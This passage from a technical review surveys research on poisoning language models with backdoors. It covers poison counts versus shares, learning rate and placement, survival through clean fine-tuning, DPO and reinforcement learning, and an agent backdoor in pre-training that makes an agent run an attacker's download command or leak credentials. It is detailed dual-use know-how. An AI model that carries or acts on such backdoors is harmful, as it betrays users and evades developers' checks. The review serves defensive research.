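The equation gives 14% for $b = 1$, 48% for 2, 76% for 3 and 90% for 4. These values fit the checkpoint tests well if $b$ counts fully poisoned batches, since those tests took about four full batches to produce a strong backdoor. The paper describes $b$ as the number of poisoned samples here too, but that can't be right if a sample means one sequence, because four sequences would then be enough.

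### The learning rate

OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues varied it from 1 to 16 for language switching, with 1,000 training examples and poison counts in steps of ten. Exceeding an ASR of 80% took 90 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 1 but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. This effect was larger than any they saw from a hundredfold change in clean data.

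Raising the learning rate lowered the count, as expected, but less than proportionally. If each doubling of the learning rate had halved the count, the count at 16 would have been between five and six. Larger steps may overshoot, or a model may need a minimum variety of examples to learn that the trigger is the only part of the question that matters.

In Llama, with 10,000 training examples, lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples, though the attack could reach a high attack success rate at a range of learning rates. So a count from one fine-tuning study may not apply to another that uses a different learning rate, even if the model, data and behaviour are identical. The developer sets the learning rate, usually without thinking about poisoning, and the attacker may not know it. Lowering the learning rate would be an awkward defence, because the model would also learn less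 from the clean examples.

### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

In the experiments described so far, the poison was scattered at random. Souly and colleagues also tried putting all of it, together with the matching refusals, at the beginning or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. They tested both placements on datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with both the constant learning rate and one that fell linearly from the same starting value.

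| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread throughout | most effective | about as effective |
| All at the end | effective with 100 or more, not with 20 | ineffective |
| All at the beginning | mostly ineffective, though 20 may leave some effect | mostly ineffective |

Poison at the end of a run is dangerous only if the model is still learning quickly at that point, which explains the results for a falling learning rate. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples ends with 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, and the learning rate falls to zero. The poison is then in the last 2% of training, where the learning rate averages only 1% of its starting value. If the same examples were spread throughout training, the average would be 50%.

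Souly and colleagues report that, at a constant rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. They reason that because the two cases differ only in the clean fine-tuning, it must make a new backdoor harder to learn without completely removing an old one. In support, they found that poisoning at the end took fewer poisoned examples with the 1,000-example dataset than with the 10,000-example one. They have no good explanation for why clean fine-tuning has this effect.

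However, the paper is inconsistent about early poison. Captions to the same results describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective for both dataset sizes. The two descriptions are compatible if "sufficient" means only that some of the backdoor remained after the clean data, while the same amount of late poison produced almost no backdoor. The figure of 20 is therefore not a reliable count for an attack at the start of fine-tuning.

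The number of gradient steps could explain why concentrated poison worked less well than scattered poison. Placed together, 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so the model takes only one or two steps on them. Scattered over 10,000 examples, the same 20 poisoned examples would appear in nearly 20 separate batches. The number of steps doesn't explain why poison at the beginning and poison at the end had different effects, since the block is the same size in both cases.

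The optimiser might account for some of that difference. If training used Adam with its usual settings, a new gradient would contribute only a tenth of its weight to the running average at first, and most of its influence would come over the following steps. Poisoned examples in the last two steps would therefore lose most of their influence when training ended, while those at the beginning would have hundreds of steps to take effect. A block with 100 poisoned examples takes six or seven steps, so it would lose less of its influence. This would not explain why a longer clean history raised the count needed at the end, which remains an open question.

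The Pythia checkpoint tests showed no such effect of earlier clean training, but their much larger doses of poisoned data could have hidden one. Developers normally shuffle fine-tuning data, and in these experiments the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were evenly spaced.

### Different behaviours, different counts

A separate group found a similar threshold a month later. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Their poisoned examples paired a harmful request and the trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. Beyond about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models nearly always agreed to requests containing the trigger, and in 60% to 80% of cases they then produced harmful content. The threshold did not clearly depend on the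 model or dataset size.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to agree after about 50 examples, but then stopped writing, so its ASR for harmful content was close to zero. The attack therefore worked on both kinds of model if agreement counts as success, but only on Llama if success requires a harmful answer. When Tan and colleagues attached the trigger to harmless requests instead, the threshold for agreement rose to about 150. Even then, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 5% without the trigger. The count therefore depends on how closely the poisoned examples resemble the situation where the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

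Simple labelling tasks can need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model, with a backdoor that made it label such prompts as harmless. The average ASR over three seeds was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Lelle added the poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, so the model saw each example five or six times. With 24 poisoned examples, that made about 135 exposures to poisoned data.

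Lelle found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family needed fewer poisoned examples. Its ASR was 58% with five and close to the maximum with 15. This fits the 2024 evidence that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. Trainable capacity also mattered. In LoRA, the added weights for each layer are the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is the width of their thin side. With 25 poisoned examples, a rank of 8 gave an average ASR of 53%, while ranks of 16 and 32 both gave 100%. The smaller rank therefore limited the backdoor, and it hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs.

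The backdoor at the other end of the range makes an agent run an extra command while it carries out the user's request. *SilentCall* used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a run as successful if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

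Two features of that attack could explain why it needed over ten times as much poison as language switching. The model had to reproduce an exact command and still do the requested work. The trigger was subtle, because poisoned and clean conversations differed only in the year given to the model before the request. Near the threshold, the training seed made a large difference. In one setting, four runs had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7% but almost identical training losses, so a developer could not tell from the loss alone which had learned the backdoor.

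### Choosing the examples

Most studies pick their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, tested how much this choice matters. In three backdoor settings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they kept the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The ASR still ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples they used.

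Examples interact, so ranking them by their individual estimated effects is not enough to find the best set. Two weaker examples that complement each other may work better than two stronger ones that teach the model nearly the same thing. Testing every set is also impractical, because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from 900 candidates. Muhamed and colleagues therefore used a few hundred fine-tuning runs to train a model that predicts the ASR of a whole set, then tested only the most promising sets. On average, this raised the ASR by 30 percentage points over the strongest methods that score examples one by one.

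Counts from randomly chosen poisoned examples, including those for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, describe a typical set. An attacker who chooses the examples well may need fewer, so these counts are not a safe lower limit. But finding a good set takes hundreds of trial runs on a similar model and dataset, and the attacker must be able to predict what the developer will train on.

### Rates in newer fine-tuning studies

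Some newer work still gives its doses as percentages. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned datasets that teach models to reason step by step before answering. They changed the reasoning in some examples but not the questions or the correct final answers. The attack had no trigger phrase and aimed to change the model's responses on a chosen topic that did not appear in the training questions.

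The paper's standard poison rate was 1%. In a dataset of 1,000 examples about science, mathematics and other subjects, this meant 10 poisoned examples. After training on it, a 14-billion-parameter model recommended a made-up textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials. In a dataset of 20,000 programming examples, the same rate meant 200 poisoned examples, and the model used an unverified software library in 98% of the relevant answers. The paper reports an attack success rate of over 80% at a poison rate of 2%, which would be 20 examples in the smaller dataset.

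Ten poisoned examples is very few, but training made three passes over the data, so the model was exposed to them 30 times in total. Reasoning examples can also contain thousands of tokens each, far more than a short question and answer. The ASR rose with model size and with the number of passes, levelling off after three or four passes. It also depended on what the attack tried to teach. With the same number of poisoned examples, an attempt to teach the model a false idea about chemistry succeeded in only 43% of answers, perhaps because the model had already learned the correct idea in pre-training.

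Reporting the amount of poison as a percentage makes some sense for this attack, because the attacker publishes the entire dataset and can poison as much of it as they like. The practical limit is how much they can poison before a user might notice, which may depend on the share. But the two main results cannot show whether success depends on the share or the count, because Chaudhari and colleagues changed both the task and the dataset size. The 200 poisoned programming examples may have been many more than necessary. Repeating that experiment with 10, 20 and 50 poisoned examples among the same 20,000 would show how many the attack needs.

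In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a different goal for the attacker. They used poisoned examples to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed to its training data. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions they could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

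## 2025 and 2026: how much poison survives later clean training

Souly and colleagues measured nearly all their counts by testing models as soon as the poisoned training ended. A real developer would usually keep training the model on clean data. An attacker who wants to affect the finished assistant therefore needs enough poison to install a backdoor and for some of the backdoor to remain after the clean training. Anthropic lists making an attack resist post-training as a further difficulty for attackers. The gap between the amount of poison needed to install a backdoor and the amount needed for it to last seems to depend mostly on whether the later training corrects the planted behaviour or leaves it alone.

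### Slow decay during clean pre-training

In their resumed Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues waited until the ASR for switching to German was close to 100%, then trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared three mixtures with different densities and spacings. One lost ASR faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 clean steps. So two backdoors that look equally strong when the poisoning stops can last for different lengths of time. Souly and colleagues don't try to derive a rule from these three curves, which seems right.

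They also measured the ASR in the run described earlier, in which 995 clean batches followed five poisoned ones. It fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps $t$:

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx s - k\,\log_{10} t$$

Here $s$ is the ASR after the first clean step and $k$ is the drop in ASR for every tenfold increase in clean training. Under this formula, the ASR falls by $2k$ between step 10 and step 1,000. It would fall by only about $2.2k$ more between step 1,000 and step 143,000, the length of Pythia's whole run.

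That extrapolates far beyond a short test. The 995 steps came at the end of the run, when the learning rate was so low that the weights were hardly changing. Even 1,700 steps cover only 3.6 billion tokens, about 1.2% of Pythia's training. Olmo 3 trained on at least 150 billion tokens of selected text between its main pre-training and post-training. If that text contained no poison, this clean stage would be over 40 times as long as 1,700 Pythia steps, and nobody seems to have measured how much of a backdoor would remain after it.

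Decay during the main pre-training stage is less of a problem for an attacker whose documents are scattered at random, because the model keeps seeing them until near the end. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the last one appears, on average, about a billion tokens before training ends. Decay matters more if the poisoned documents appear only in an early part of the corpus.

### Fifty to a hundred corrective examples

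Post-training can weaken a backdoor much faster than clean pre-training. Souly and colleagues ran what they call simulated alignment on their language-switching models. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. These examples contained no trigger, so a developer could write them without knowing that a backdoor existed.

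The researchers started with two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, which they had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples respectively among 10,000. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, the attack success rate was below 30%, but even 1,000 did not bring it to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions using a separate set of 52,000 examples.

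About 100 targeted examples reversed most of the effect of 90 to 180 poisoned ones. The thousands of ordinary English examples in the poisoned dataset had not prevented the backdoor at all.

Ordinary clean data can also remove a backdoor, but it takes far more examples. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and continued with harmless requests and answers, the ASR for harmful compliance fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 examples, however much poison the model had seen. (They report this as 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples in batches of 32 would be about 3,100 steps.) The models and behaviours differ, so the thousandfold gap between 100 and 100,000 only roughly indicates how much the content of the clean data matters.

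Souly and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning may work against backdoors, but their test favoured the developer because every corrective example taught the model not to answer in German, which was the planted behaviour. Safety training similarly targets harmful compliance, because developers know they want refusals. They are less likely to have examples that correct a behaviour they haven't anticipated. The GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor may also have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a small number of weights, which would then have held the whole backdoor.

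### Backdoors planted in fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family on large amounts of malicious data, planting backdoors that made it add vulnerabilities to code or reply with a hostile sentence. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective treatment tried against them, especially in smaller models.

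Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that this training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but it did not measure the smallest dose that survives. A model fine-tuned on a large malicious dataset has probably learned the behaviour far more thoroughly than one that had 250 poisoned documents in its pre-training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a minimal dose would last.

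Newer work has used doses closer to the minimum. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR of over 90% for harmful compliance, which agrees well with the earlier fine-tuning counts. But clean preference training afterward reduced the ASR to nearly zero at every model size, whether it used DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses scores from a separate reward model. The DPO runs had about 22 poisoned examples, and the PPO runs had 90.

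The number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor to survive is therefore unknown, but it's higher than the number that installed it. In the PPO experiments, poisoning 5% of the preference data had no meaningful effect by itself, but it restored the backdoor in models that had also been through the poisoned fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. That seems fair, since a model with no trace of the first backdoor should have responded to the later poison like a model that never had one.

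Most of a backdoor also disappeared in experiments on agents. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer who is unaware of it trains the model further to fix software. The researchers installed a backdoor that made the agent send out private credentials, using 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair having one example with the trigger and one without. They then ran 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

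| Model | ASR when supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the backdoor's weakening came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. This makes sense if the reward depends only on whether the agent solved the task. An agent that never encounters the trigger during training never leaks anything, so the backdoor doesn't lower its reward.

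These percentages come from one response to each of 100 triggered prompts, so changes of a point or two are not meaningful. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's percentage rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts this could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again. The largest model also solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks after the attack, down from 33.7% before it, so a developer would probably have rejected it before training it further.

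Fine-tuning on clean data removes some simple backdoors almost completely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), it reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model. *Sleeper Agents* may make backdoors seem more durable than they usually are.

Later fine-tuning can also change a backdoor without removing it. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues installed a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent, then fine-tuned the agent on a second, known backdoor. They report that the second erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the first backdoor survived whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour. These other outcomes add up to 44 experiments, or 38% of the total, which doesn't match the 56% figure, so the exact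 share is uncertain. The researchers also found traces of the trigger in the internal calculations of a model that no longer showed the first behaviour. This fits Sanderson and colleagues' view that training can stop a backdoor from acting while leaving part of it in place.

### An agent trained from scratch on poisoned text

All of these fine-tuning experiments start from a backdoor the model learned late, often from examples in nearly the same format as the test. Text that an attacker posts on the web has a much longer route into a model, and Hu and colleagues studied that whole route in October 2026.

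They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. At their main dose, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about 100 million tokens, or 500,000 documents at roughly 200 tokens each. They trained each poisoned model with three random seeds and then put it through clean post-training, to turn it into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a terminal:

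- Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, with five passes over the data. Nearly half were terminal tasks, and about 15,000 were safe replies to risky requests.
- DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that downloads and executes a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was either a rare string or ordinary-looking text that would occur naturally on the target's computers.

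Their headline ASR counts at least one success in 32 responses, but the share of single responses is the better figure to set beside most other studies. After all stages of post-training, the results were:

| Trigger | Model | At least one success in 32 | Range over three seeds | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
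| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure therefore corresponds to about one response in two, which is still a worrying rate for running a stranger's program. For the rare string, 10.5% corresponds to fewer than one response in fifty.

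The two columns also show that the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If every triggered prompt had the same 1.8% chance per response, about 44% of prompts would give at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the command appeared in roughly one response in six (1.8 divided by 10.5), and on the other 90% it never appeared. An attacker would gain less from repeating the same request than the 32-response measure might suggest, and more from reaching many different requests.

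Poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, and models trained without poison never issued it. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pre-training, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

We can't tell how much of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% comes from the trigger itself, because the two triggers were tested on different kinds of prompts. The prompts with ordinary text were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural way to do that. The prompts with the rare string were for unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. With those prompts, the agent had to abandon the user's task to run the script.

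### Why this backdoor came through post-training

With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average ASR of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The ASR after pre-training was only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% between seeds. This is not a reliable starting figure, because the base model had not yet been trained on the format of the test. Supervised fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor while making the rest visible, so these experiments show how much of it remained at the end but not what fraction survived.

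The later stages can be judged more directly, and their results differ sharply from those of Sanderson and colleagues. Both groups ran clean DPO on preference pairs from the same public collection to teach the model to prefer harmless replies. This reduced the backdoor to nearly zero in one case and left it almost unchanged in the other.

The most likely reason is that the planted behaviours differ. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and training on the preference pairs directly discourages that. The same training doesn't teach an agent to avoid running a particular command during a routine setup task. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish survived safety training while harmful compliance did not.

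However, the two experiments differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues used a far larger dose to plant their backdoor in pre-training. Their DPO stage was also short, with about 220 updates at one-fortieth of the learning rate they used for supervised fine-tuning. A longer or stronger DPO stage might have weakened the backdoor even without targeting it. Their whole post-training was small by commercial standards, especially the reinforcement learning, which used 200 tasks.

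With the dose and the amount of clean text fixed, ASR rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But larger models may instead have learned the association more strongly, as Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest. A test at the end of training can't distinguish between these explanations. Other evidence on size and survival is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but Zhan and colleagues' results show no steady trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters, and clean preference training worked at all the sizes that Sanderson and colleagues tried.

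### From 500,000 documents down to 2,500

Half a million documents is a lot for an attacker to place, so Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses. They ran each dose once, using the rare string, the largest model and the same 100 billion tokens.

| Poison rate (tokens) | Documents | At least one success in 32 | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
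| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The last row is the basis for the claim that the backdoor survives even at a rate of 0.0005%. There were 1,000 test prompts, so 1.4% means 14 prompts. About 22 of 32,000 responses contained the command. The effect is very small but probably real, since the same model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

Oddly, in the last two rows, 20 times as much poison gave a lower ASR. Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to noise from using a single seed. When they delivered the trigger slightly differently, the same two models gave 0.4% and 1.7%, in the same order, so the difference seems to come from the particular models. One run each can't show whether the dose affected the result.

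The drop from the first row to the second is also less certain than it looks. The run at 0.1% was one of the three seeds from the main experiment, and it had the highest ASR. The lowest was 3.8%. Had the table used that seed, the tenfold cut in dose would have reduced the ASR by a factor of about five instead of 25.

### Whether these runs support a constant count

The additional runs on Chinchilla-optimal data used 15 billion tokens for the smallest model, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest. This is the right design for testing whether a fixed number of poisoned documents has the same effect as models and corpora grow together. The results, including the matching runs from the table above, neither support nor refute a constant count.

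The zeros at 250 documents, reported earlier, fit a constant count, but if all the doses were too small, they would also fit a constant share or almost any other rule. At 2,500 documents with the rare string, the smallest model had an ASR of 0.1% and the largest 1.4%, and there was no run for the middle size. The difference might mean that larger models need fewer documents, but the attack succeeded on only 1 of 1,000 prompts in the smallest model and 14 of 1,000 in the largest. At 50,000 documents, there was no trend with size, and only the middle model had an ASR above 1%, at 20.8%.

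The middle figure is also odd because that model had a stronger backdoor than models trained on more poison. It had 1.7 billion parameters and saw 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, models of the same size saw ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the rate, but their ASR averaged only 4.0%, with 9.4% for the best seed. The longer training on clean text may have contributed to the difference, but variation between seeds could easily explain all of it.

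The ordinary-text trigger would have suited this comparison better, because its effect is large enough to measure. But Hu and colleagues tested it in these runs only at 250 and 2,500 documents, and in the largest model only at 250. So the number of documents needed to leave a working backdoor in that model could be anywhere between a few hundred and half a million. Three or four runs at, say, 10,000 and 50,000 documents would narrow that range considerably.

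### The same number of tokens, with very different results

As noted earlier, the 2,500 documents contained slightly more tokens than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. One might conclude that post-training removed nearly all of the agent backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 result makes that doubtful:

| | Souly and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
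| Behaviour | gibberish | gibberish | running a command |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| All training tokens | up to 260 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Clean post-training before the test | none | supervised fine-tuning and DPO | supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Outcome | worked at all four sizes | clear effect remained | command on 1.4% of prompts |

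Hu and colleagues' run at 0.01% used ten times as much poison as Zhang and colleagues' run in a corpus of the same size, yet the command appeared on only 0.8% of prompts. They measured the ASR after every stage, and it was already 0.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO and reinforcement learning did not cause the low rate. The behaviour itself therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the two runs, though the model sizes and fine-tuning data also differed.

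The command should be harder to learn than gibberish for three reasons. First, almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the command works only if the model reproduces the attacker's web address exactly. Second, most of each gibberish document was the planted behaviour, with hundreds of nonsense tokens after the trigger. The command takes up a small part of a document of about 200 tokens, so the same amount of poison contains much less of what the model has to learn. Third, the gibberish only had to follow the trigger in running text, whereas the agent had to apply an association learned from documents about computing in a conversation, and then act on it instead of doing the user's task.

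If the number of poisoned gradient steps determined a backdoor's strength, the agent backdoor should instead have been the stronger one. Its 2,500 documents, spread over more than 120,000 batches, give the model nearly 2,500 poisoned steps, about ten times as many as 250 documents can. Documents, tokens and steps therefore can't serve as a common unit of dose when the behaviours are this different.

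### Stated rules and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two forms. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command, without showing any assistant following it. All the agent results above come from declarations. At the 0.1% rate, the two forms compare as follows in the largest model after post-training:

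| Trigger | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

This may be surprising, because a demonstration looks much more like the situation in which the backdoor has to work. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying in a certain way, while declarations teach something closer to a fact. Clean post-training consists of many thousands of conversations that teach other ways of replying to similar requests, but these conversations rarely contradict the declared fact, so it can still influence the model's behavior.

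This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. If post-training had overwritten the demonstrations, we would expect the ASR to start high and then fall. Instead, it was near zero after pre-training, 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and about the same from then on. The model may never have learned to give the demonstrated reply outside the conversation formats it had seen, since the researchers deliberately used formats different from the final agent's. The declarations also came in a wider range of styles, which may have helped the model to generalise. Zhang and colleagues used poisoned conversations too, and their gibberish backdoor survived, so demonstrations are not always weak.

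Research on training models with artificial documents gives the explanation some support. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated many such documents as obviously machine-written, yet still learned the facts in them when trained on them. So a stated claim does not have to look authentic to have an effect. However, those documents were used in a separate training stage, rather than making up 0.1% of a web corpus.

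It is less clear whether such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to shape a model's values by training it on artificial documents between pre-training and post-training. The effects persisted through later reinforcement learning in one study, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason step by step. Hu and colleagues' agents had no comparable reasoning training, so their results don't show whether a declared rule would survive it.

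## Why the count matters more than the share, and where this fails

Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor's success better than their share of the data, but did not establish why. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text they are trained on, and that a model may need a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Another likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the poisoned examples. All three explanations could be true, and each implies conditions under which the share would start to matter.

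### Clean text rarely contradicts a rare trigger

Next-word training pushes a model to match how often each continuation follows a given context. Suppose some context occurs $K$ times in the poison and $M$ times in the clean data, and the two kinds of text always continue it differently. A model that fitted the data perfectly would then give the attacker's continuation the probability

$$\frac{K}{K+M}$$

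A nonsense string never appears in clean text, so $M$ stays at zero however much clean text the developer adds. For an ordinary topic, $M$ grows with the corpus. The table shows what happens to 250 poisoned documents when the clean text grows tenfold, assuming coverage of each topic also grows tenfold.

| Context | Clean documents with this context | Probability of the attacker's continuation | After tenfold growth |
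|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure topic | 50 | 83% | 33% |
| Well-covered topic | 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

This calculation describes where training would end up, but not how many poisoned documents it takes to get there. A single poisoned document would also give 100% in the first row, yet 100 documents were too few in the from-scratch runs. So a lack of contradiction can explain why the number needed hardly grows with the corpus, but not why it is in the low hundreds.

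The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. For example, vaccine misinformation had a much weaker effect than a gibberish backdoor at the same dose. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly in pre-training by holding the poison fixed and varying how often the trigger appears in clean text with a normal continuation. If the explanation is right, the amount of clean data should matter more for triggers that occur naturally, such as the ordinary text in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, than for nonsense strings.

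### Forgetting without contradiction

A model can also forget something that nothing contradicts, because every update changes weights that many behaviours share. A simple calculation shows how this could affect the count. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by an amount $g$, and this effect shrinks to about 37% (a factor of $1/e$) over every $T$ tokens of clean text. If $K$ documents are spread evenly over a run of $D$ tokens, the strength at the end is roughly

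$$S \approx gK \cdot \frac{1-e^{-D/T}}{D/T}$$

When $D$ is much smaller than $T$, the fraction is close to 1 and only the count matters. The strength falls to about $gT \times K/D$ once $D$ is much larger than $T$, so only the share matters there. The same model could therefore depend on the count in a short run and on the share in a very long one.

The from-scratch runs can't rule this out. Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million-parameter model on 6 to 24 billion tokens and saw no clear change in the number of documents needed. If $T$ were 100 billion tokens, the 24-billion-token run would need only about 9% more documents than the 6-billion-token run, which would be hard to notice. But a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's, would need about 53 times as many as the 24-billion-token run.

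That figure is probably too high, because backdoors don't seem to fade exponentially. In the Pythia tests, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so forgetting slowed over time. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that when a model trained on one special batch of text and then went back to ordinary data, the share of the batch it remembered fell to a floor above zero. The floor was higher for larger models, and repeating the batch raised it slightly. If a poisoned document also leaves a lasting trace, a few hundred of them could add up even with a billion clean tokens between one and the next.

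However, research on memorisation also provides the best evidence that dilution is real. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. After removing matching text from the corpus, they inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, some once and others up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller corpus.

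Nothing in the larger corpus contradicted these passwords, so a model can lose some of what it learns even without contradiction. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, inserting the text at different phases of training, and found that models can forget text they stop seeing. When a password appears once at a random point, an average of 50 billion tokens follow it in the smaller corpus and 250 billion in the larger one.

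A gibberish backdoor may be less sensitive to dilution because almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas reproducing a password requires the exact string. Another possible reason is that the backdoor appeared hundreds of times in training, although some of the inserted texts appeared that often too. But the two studies may not disagree, because Wei and colleagues trained their smaller model on up to 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, while Souly and colleagues used at most twice that amount. A backdoor might show the same dilution in a small model trained on 22 times the optimal amount.

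### How often a model must see a fact

Ordinary text doesn't contradict an invented fact, just as it doesn't contradict a backdoor with a rare trigger. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The 250 poisoned documents fall within the steep part of that range, so 250 is not a surprisingly low number. But the tasks are too different for this result to predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

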